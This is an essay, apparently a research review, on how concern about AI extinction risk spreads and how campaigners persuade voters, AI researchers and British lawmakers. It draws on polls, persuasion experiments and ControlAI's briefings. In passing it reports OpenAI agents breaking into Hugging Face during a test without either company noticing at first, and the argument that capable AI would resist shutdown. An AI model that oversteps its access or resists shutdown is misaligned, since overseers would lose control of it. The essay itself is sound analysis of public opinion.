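Better data may already exist if a pollster was running a survey on 8 September. Researchers could then compare people who answered just before Coxon's post with those who answered just after. This would give a fairly good estimate of the post's effect if the two groups were otherwise alike, but people who answer a survey late often differ from those who answer at once.

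### Focusing events

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible event, such as an oil spill or a plane crash, that makes people pay attention to a problem. Such an event can make an issue more important to people without changing what they believe about it. Someone who already thought oil tankers were dangerous may demand new rules only after a spill.

AI had plenty of room to become more important to voters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June. In it, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

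Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical to voters until they see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He compares this to abortion. Polls showed that Americans didn't want the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but they didn't show how much overturning it would hurt Republicans. That became clear only after the court did so in 2022. One of his colleagues worries that only a crisis would have the same effect on opinion about AI.

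The comparison may exaggerate what an AI incident can do. The Supreme Court's decision changed the law for millions of women at once. The Hugging Face break-in harmed a company that most people never deal with, and killed nobody. It had been public for weeks when Engagious held its second round, yet most participants hadn't heard of it. Coxon's resignation had no victims, but it was the simpler story of a young man giving up his job to warn everybody else.

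Sceptics can also use an incident to support their view. The Los Angeles Times columnist and Melanie Mitchell took the break-in as evidence that people were careless rather than that the machines were dangerous. A worse incident would be harder to dismiss, but it could direct attention to one narrow problem. If AI agents shut down a power grid, for example, legislators might protect power grids and do nothing about the agents.

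### Why attention may fade

Attention usually declines after a focusing event, even when the problem remains. Journalists need something new to report, and other events compete for space. People may assume somebody has dealt with the danger once companies and politicians make announcements. Some also lose interest in a solution when they learn what it would cost.

Concern seems to have faded in a similar way after the warnings of 2023. On 3 April, less than two weeks after the open letter calling for a pause, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov (2023) put the same question to 1,989 people on 20 November, and the figure was 43%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36% for a nearly identically worded survey of 1,110 adults at the end of 2024.

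The drop from April to November is barely larger than chance would explain. The later drop is clearer, though it could come from a difference in how the surveys recruited people. The Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, between the first two polls, and any effect on public concern was not visible by November. Nobody seems to have asked the question before the open letter, so the decline doesn't prove that the letter had raised concern.

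*Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% of respondents to an early 2026 YouGov poll were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. The question didn't name AI, and people may have had nuclear weapons or engineered viruses in mind, so we can't use this figure as a baseline for measuring the effect of that summer's incidents.

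The September warnings may follow the same course. By the midterm elections in November, the economy and health care ranked well above AI among voters' concerns. It is too early to say whether concern about extinction will fall too, and further incidents could keep it high. Because a law lasts longer than the public attention that produced it, campaigners have good reason to prepare specific proposals before the next incident.

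### Writing oneself into the future

Campaigners could also try to make the danger feel real without waiting for an incident. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a computer system that helps people write stories about their own lives in an imagined future. A participant first answers questions about her circumstances, which the system uses to write an opening, predict how the imagined event would affect her and plan a plot. She then continues the story, and whenever she pauses, the system suggests the next few words, which she can accept or ignore.

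In the first experiment, 1,007 Americans were randomly assigned to one of three tasks. Some spent about six minutes writing a personal story with the system about a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist, caused by cuts to training grants. Others read a story by an expert about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment. The rest used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment had 894 participants and the same design, except that the personal story and the expert's text were both about a cyberattack on satellites.

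Afterwards, participants rated how close the issue felt to their own lives and how strongly they supported action on it. The table shows how much higher the people who wrote the personal story scored, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with reading | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding felt close | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Support for science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 |
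| Satellite attacks felt close | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Support for satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Personal stories made both problems feel closer, even to people who disliked AI. The stories raised support for satellite security a good deal. They raised support for science funding very little, and the difference from unrelated writing could be due to chance. Effects tended to be larger among people who knew less about the subject. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a stronger effect for satellite security because it is a less polarising issue. They also measured support differently in the two experiments, which may explain some of the difference in results.

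The comparison with reading is fairer in the satellite experiment. In the first experiment, the expert's story was about a cure and the personal story was about a delay, so people may have reacted to the bad news instead of the personal details.

Neither experiment was about AI extinction, which would be harder to write about in this way. A participant can imagine her phone losing its signal and having trouble getting to work, then continue the story. If everyone dies, she can't describe her life afterwards, though she could write about the weeks beforehand or about a future in which AI has taken control and people survive. Another reason for caution is that the AI-written letters about climate change moved American parents without making them act.

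A danger can also feel close without being likely. The system helps a participant imagine that an event has happened, but gives her no evidence that it will. It could make a false alarm feel just as personal, and an AI company could use it to show her a future in which its product cures her child. If researchers try it on extinction, they should ask people how likely they think extinction is as well as how close it feels, and include a group that writes about a future in which AI turns out well.

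## Talking with acquaintances, AI researchers and lawmakers

A film, a news report or a leaflet gives everyone the same reasons to worry, and these may not answer someone who thinks people could simply switch AI off or someone who thinks climate change matters more. In a conversation, the speaker can find out which objection the listener holds and answer only that one. The listener can say if the answer doesn't satisfy her, and the speaker may discover that she is right.

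Talking to people one at a time is slow. A campaigner who talked to one new person every evening would reach 365 people in a year. Individual conversations therefore make most sense with people who already trust the speaker, or whose decisions affect many others, such as AI researchers and lawmakers.

### Listening at the door

Deep canvassing is a kind of door-to-door campaigning in which the canvasser listens a lot. She asks a voter to rate his support for a policy from 0 to 10 and explain the number, and she doesn't criticise his answer. She tells him a story about somebody the policy affects, and asks about a time when other people judged or mistreated him. They discuss whether his experience is relevant to the policy, and then she asks him to rate his support again.

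The first famous study of the method was fraudulent. In 2014 *Science* published a report that one conversation with a gay canvasser could change people's views of same-sex marriage for months. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found signs that the data were invented, and the journal retracted the paper. They then ran their own trial in Miami, where conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people. Three months later, voters who had these conversations were still less prejudiced than voters who had talked to a canvasser about recycling.

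In 2020 Kalla and Broockman reported three more experiments, with 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. In the first, which was about immigration, conversations that included an exchange of stories had a small standardised effect, about 0.08, that lasted at least four months. Conversations that offered only arguments had no measurable effect. Nobody has shown a lasting effect for the messages about AI extinction.

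These trials were about prejudice, and the method may not suit AI risk. A voter who remembers being mistreated may feel more sympathy for an immigrant, but nothing he remembers will help him judge how likely AI is to escape human control. Remembering a time when an employer ignored a warning might make him take warnings more seriously, whether or not the warning about AI is sound.

Another experiment suggests that arguments can work when they address a person's own reasons. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why, and an AI model replied to those reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Doubting AI risk is more like doubting a factual claim than like prejudice, so this experiment may be the better comparison. But a speaker who warns of extinction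 can't disprove a sceptic's view the way the model could often disprove a conspiracy theory.

### Seven minutes with a chatbot, then a petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversation makes people act. British adults talked with an AI model that tried to get them to sign one of ten real petitions, on subjects from nuclear war to the treatment of pigs. A control group talked with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling. The conversations averaged about seven minutes. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

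In the first study, which had 8,000 participants, the conversation raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, which had 9,950, it raised the share by 19.7 points. These are large effects for such a short conversation, but the researchers paid people to stay and talk, and signing a petition online takes little effort.

The second study compared eight strategies. Giving people facts increased their support for the petition the most but was the worst way to get them to sign it (16.2 points). Helping them plan when and how to act produced more signatures (21.2 points), and a mixture of all the strategies produced the most (23.7 points). Conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and produced signatures mainly among people who did.

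Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between how well an approach changed opinions and how well it produced signatures. This evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because they compared only 15 experimental conditions in the first study and 8 strategies in the second. The correlation across the eight strategies was 0.18, which is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Still, in both studies, facts did more to change opinions than to produce signatures. That is a problem for campaigners, because most tests of messages about AI risk have measured opinions, and the text that best persuades a sceptic may not be the one that gets a worried person to write to a senator.

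None of the petitions was about extinction from AI. The closest was a Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament petition about stopping the risk of nuclear war. Results were fairly consistent across petitions, so the subject of mass death doesn't seem to have stopped people from signing. The study also didn't compare the conversation with a leaflet, so we can't tell from it how much the conversation itself contributed. The chatbot that argues with people who doubt AI will kill everyone is closer in subject, but its maker had only the ratings that users chose to leave to judge it by.

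### What AI researchers told Vael Gates

The *“AI Risk Discussions” website* describes the largest set of one-to-one conversations with AI researchers about the risk, 97 interviews that Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford University, held in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of the interviewees at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences, which makes them more representative than volunteers would have been. The interviews took place before ChatGPT came out that November, so they may not reflect what researchers think now.

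Gates presented many of the researchers with two familiar arguments: that developers may be unable to give a highly capable system the goals they intend, and that such a system would resist shutdown. Gates and Maheen Shermohammed later analysed the interviews and found researchers fairly evenly split on both, so neither argument stood out as more convincing.

Some objections came up repeatedly. Researchers said that developers would test a system and catch its faults before releasing it, that nobody would give it such a badly designed goal, or that people would supervise it. Others said that humans have conflicting goals too, and society copes. Some worried more about people misusing AI. The objection about testing looks weaker since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, although a defender could say that the purpose of testing is to reveal such faults.

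A few months later, Gates asked the interviewees whether the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. About half said yes, and roughly one in seven said it had led them to do something new at work. That compares well with Field's experiment, in which a short reading hardly changed AI experts' views. But Gates had no control group, and a lasting effect could also mean that the interview had made a researcher more confident that the danger was small.

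In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates (2022) advises anyone continuing the work to be friendly and know the arguments well, and says the conversations revealed gaps in Gates's own understanding.

Later projects have kept the format but haven't measured its effect. AI Impacts' *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* asks researchers to estimate the chance of extinction by 2100, then focuses on which evidence they find most convincing. *AI Safety* (2024) is a participant's account of a conversation with Jeffrey Ladish and Eli Tyre, two AI safety researchers who had invited sceptics to talk for 30 to 60 minutes. Ladish and Tyre wanted people who knew some of the arguments but couldn't see how AI would take over. They planned to explain their concerns briefly, hear objections, and then discuss whatever seemed most relevant to both sides. A simple trial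 could randomly assign people who answer such an invitation to have a conversation either now or in three months, and compare the two groups' estimates before the second group has its conversations.

### ControlAI's briefings in Parliament

ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, began briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that about one in three of those she met by mid-May 2025 signed the group's statement. Her follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports 140 first briefings by February 2026, 14 of them with staff only, and over 100 supporters.

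By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 supporters, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* The post was written by members of a group that works with ControlAI, which they declare as a conflict of interest. It reports more than 160 meetings and that 48.5% of the lawmakers who had one then signed. If nearly all of these meetings were first briefings, about 78 people signed after one, and the other 47 or so must have signed before a meeting or without one.

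García Martínez's account could explain this. The first signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters took the greatest risk of looking foolish. Once there were 40 or 50, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, and politicians found it easier to join people they trusted. This fits the idea that fear of ridicule keeps people quiet. But AI was also in the news more often by then, and ControlAI had had a year to improve its explanation.

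García Martínez starts her meetings with lawmakers by showing them the Center for AI Safety's statement and letting them read the names of those who signed it, rather than by asserting that AI could kill everyone. She then explains what worries the signatories. An appeal to expert opinion came last among the arguments AI Impacts tested online, so its apparent success in Parliament is surprising. Politicians, unlike anonymous survey respondents, may need a respectable authority to cite when somebody asks why they signed.

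She also listens for the belief behind a vague "that won't happen". One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. Hardly anyone would say yes, but the parliamentarian could say no and still trust this particular board to act. It would be more useful to ask what the board would need to know in order to act, and who would tell it.

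Another lawmaker interrupted her explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", so she now mentions practical steps earlier. Researchers drew the same lesson about efficacy from health warnings. She also found that lawmakers' reactions differed less by party than she had expected, and she advises against changing the message to suit each party, because lawmakers will notice.

These are one advocate's impressions. She didn't vary her approach at random, so she can't know which parts worked. ControlAI could test whether the briefings work at all by listing lawmakers it hasn't met, inviting a random half, and comparing how often the two halves mention the danger in parliamentary debates.

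### What a lawmaker's signature shows

The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. A lawmaker who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million could honestly sign it, because it mentions extinction only when reporting what other people have said.

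Lawmakers may also sign to please a colleague or a constituent. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that they think her cause is stupid, so she looks for actions rather than compliments. Signing carries some risk, and several staff members and MPs had told her nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. A signature is therefore better evidence than a friendly meeting, but it mainly shows that the signer thinks the subject is respectable and wants regulation.

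Speaking in public takes more commitment. lgonza counts 20 public statements about extinction risk that came out of the briefings. Even if each came from a different supporter, only 16% of the 125 made one. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, MPs proposed an amendment that would let the government order data centres or AI models to shut down in an emergency. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government has since rejected such a "kill switch".

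On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same day, so his warning can't have prompted the bill, though the summer's incidents may have helped. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support.

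Fewer people signed the letter than had backed the milder statement by May, when it had 93 supporters in Westminster. Some of those supporters may have had too little time to sign the letter, while others may have been willing to say that experts are worried but not to ask for a ban.

Similar work in the United States is at an earlier stage. lgonza reports that ControlAI, with the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time employees, had met 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices in roughly nine months. The post gives no American figure to compare with the 125 British supporters. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti, who runs ControlAI, says the group has shared a draft bill with offices in both parties.

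Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence on 23 and 24 September. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that both went to committees and neither has become law. The bills came after the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, so it would be hard to tell how much any briefing contributed.

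García Martínez quotes another advocate who said that many American lawmakers' offices lacked basic information. In December 2024, at least five offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers, and one member of the House of Representatives didn't know that people can't simply look inside a language model to see how it works. Telling politicians such facts is useful even if they never come to believe that AI could cause human extinction.

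### One remark to three sceptics

In this invented and untested example, a speaker tells three acquaintances, on separate occasions, "I think there's a real chance that AI will kill everyone, maybe within our lifetimes." Each answers, "I don't worry about that."

People might give that answer for at least three reasons: they think extinction is improbable, they think other problems matter more, or they avoid the subject because it upsets them. To find out which applies, the speaker can ask, "Suppose you found out that the chance was one in ten. Would that change anything for you?"

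| | Answer | Fitting reply | A good reason for the speaker to update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | "Of course, but it's nowhere near that. Somebody would switch it off." | "When OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July, neither company knew at first. How would anyone know in time?" | Anna shows that new monitoring reliably catches such agents within minutes, even when they try to hide |
| Ben | "Not much. People are dying on hospital waiting lists now." | "I don't want to take money from hospitals. Would you support inspections if the AI companies paid for them?" | Ben shows that Parliament has time for only one of two bills, and that the one on hospitals would probably save more lives |
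| Carla | "I'd honestly rather not think about it." | "That's fine, let's talk about something else. If you ever want to come back to it, ask me." | Carla later explains that she has looked for something useful to do, and the speaker can't name anything either |

The question sets the probability aside by supposing that the risk is one in ten. Anna would care if the risk were that high, so she and the speaker disagree about the facts. Ben wouldn't change his priorities much, so more evidence about AI agents wouldn't address his objection. The speaker should say that one in ten is only a supposition, or it may anchor the listener's own estimate. Someone who had never come across the idea would probably answer with a question and need an explanation first.

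Each good reason changes a different belief. Anna's should lower the speaker's estimate of the risk, at least for disasters that could happen only if nobody noticed. Ben's shouldn't change that estimate, but it might change what she campaigns for this year. Carla's has no bearing on how dangerous AI is, but it shows that the speaker has been alarming people without offering them anything to do.

A speaker who never changes her mind in these conversations may be right, but she may also not be listening. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* reports interviews with sceptical effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good it can. Most had spent at least ten hours on the subject, and nearly half worked with AI at least occasionally. The interviewer, who had studied AI safety for about 150 hours, found only a few of their arguments convincing and did not meaningfully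 change his position, though he came away with a much better appreciation of the counterarguments. It is easy to decide after a conversation that no objection was good enough, so it would help to write down beforehand what a sceptic would have to show.

### Limits of honest persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade participants, and explained this to the participants afterwards. A campaigner who hid this aim from a neighbour would be deceiving him, even if every fact she gave was true. If she hopes he will sign something, she should tell him near the start, and she should be just as candid about which danger worries her most.

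A speaker should also say how sure she is. García Martínez advises people who brief lawmakers to be open about their certainty and to admit when a question is outside their expertise. Yet she writes, as if it were settled, that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably". Many AI experts think it could be. A speaker can argue for a ban without claiming to know this, by saying that nobody has shown how to build superintelligence safely and that a mistake could be permanent.

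Diagnosing the listener rarely helps. PauseAI does this when it attributes rejection of the danger to fear and denial. Someone told that her objection is a coping mechanism has no good way to reply, because any further objection will look like more coping.

Speakers should be especially careful with dates. PauseAI notes that every past prediction of the end of the world has been wrong, and that many people expect this one to be wrong too. If a speaker says AI will kill everyone by 2030 and it doesn't, listeners will have good reason to distrust her next warning. If she says there is a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, she should also say that this means it probably won't happen in that time.

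She should still treat survival as evidence. Suppose she thinks two accounts of AI are equally likely. Under the first, the chance of extinction this decade is 20%, and under the second it is practically zero, which together give her estimate of 10%. If everyone is alive at the end of the decade, her confidence in the first account should fall from 50% to about 44%. A speaker who works this out in advance can tell listeners how much surviving the decade would change her mind. She will also find it harder to push the date back later without admitting that she has learned something.

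The warning may also distress the listener. PauseAI suggests reminding people who seem unmoved by the end of the world that everyone they care about would die. That might make someone who has treated the subject as a game take it seriously, but it could keep an anxious person or a new parent awake for weeks without teaching them anything new about how likely extinction is. The speaker should ask before going into detail, and stop when the listener wants to stop. She can suggest something to do, such as writing to a representative, but she shouldn't promise that one letter will make anyone safe.
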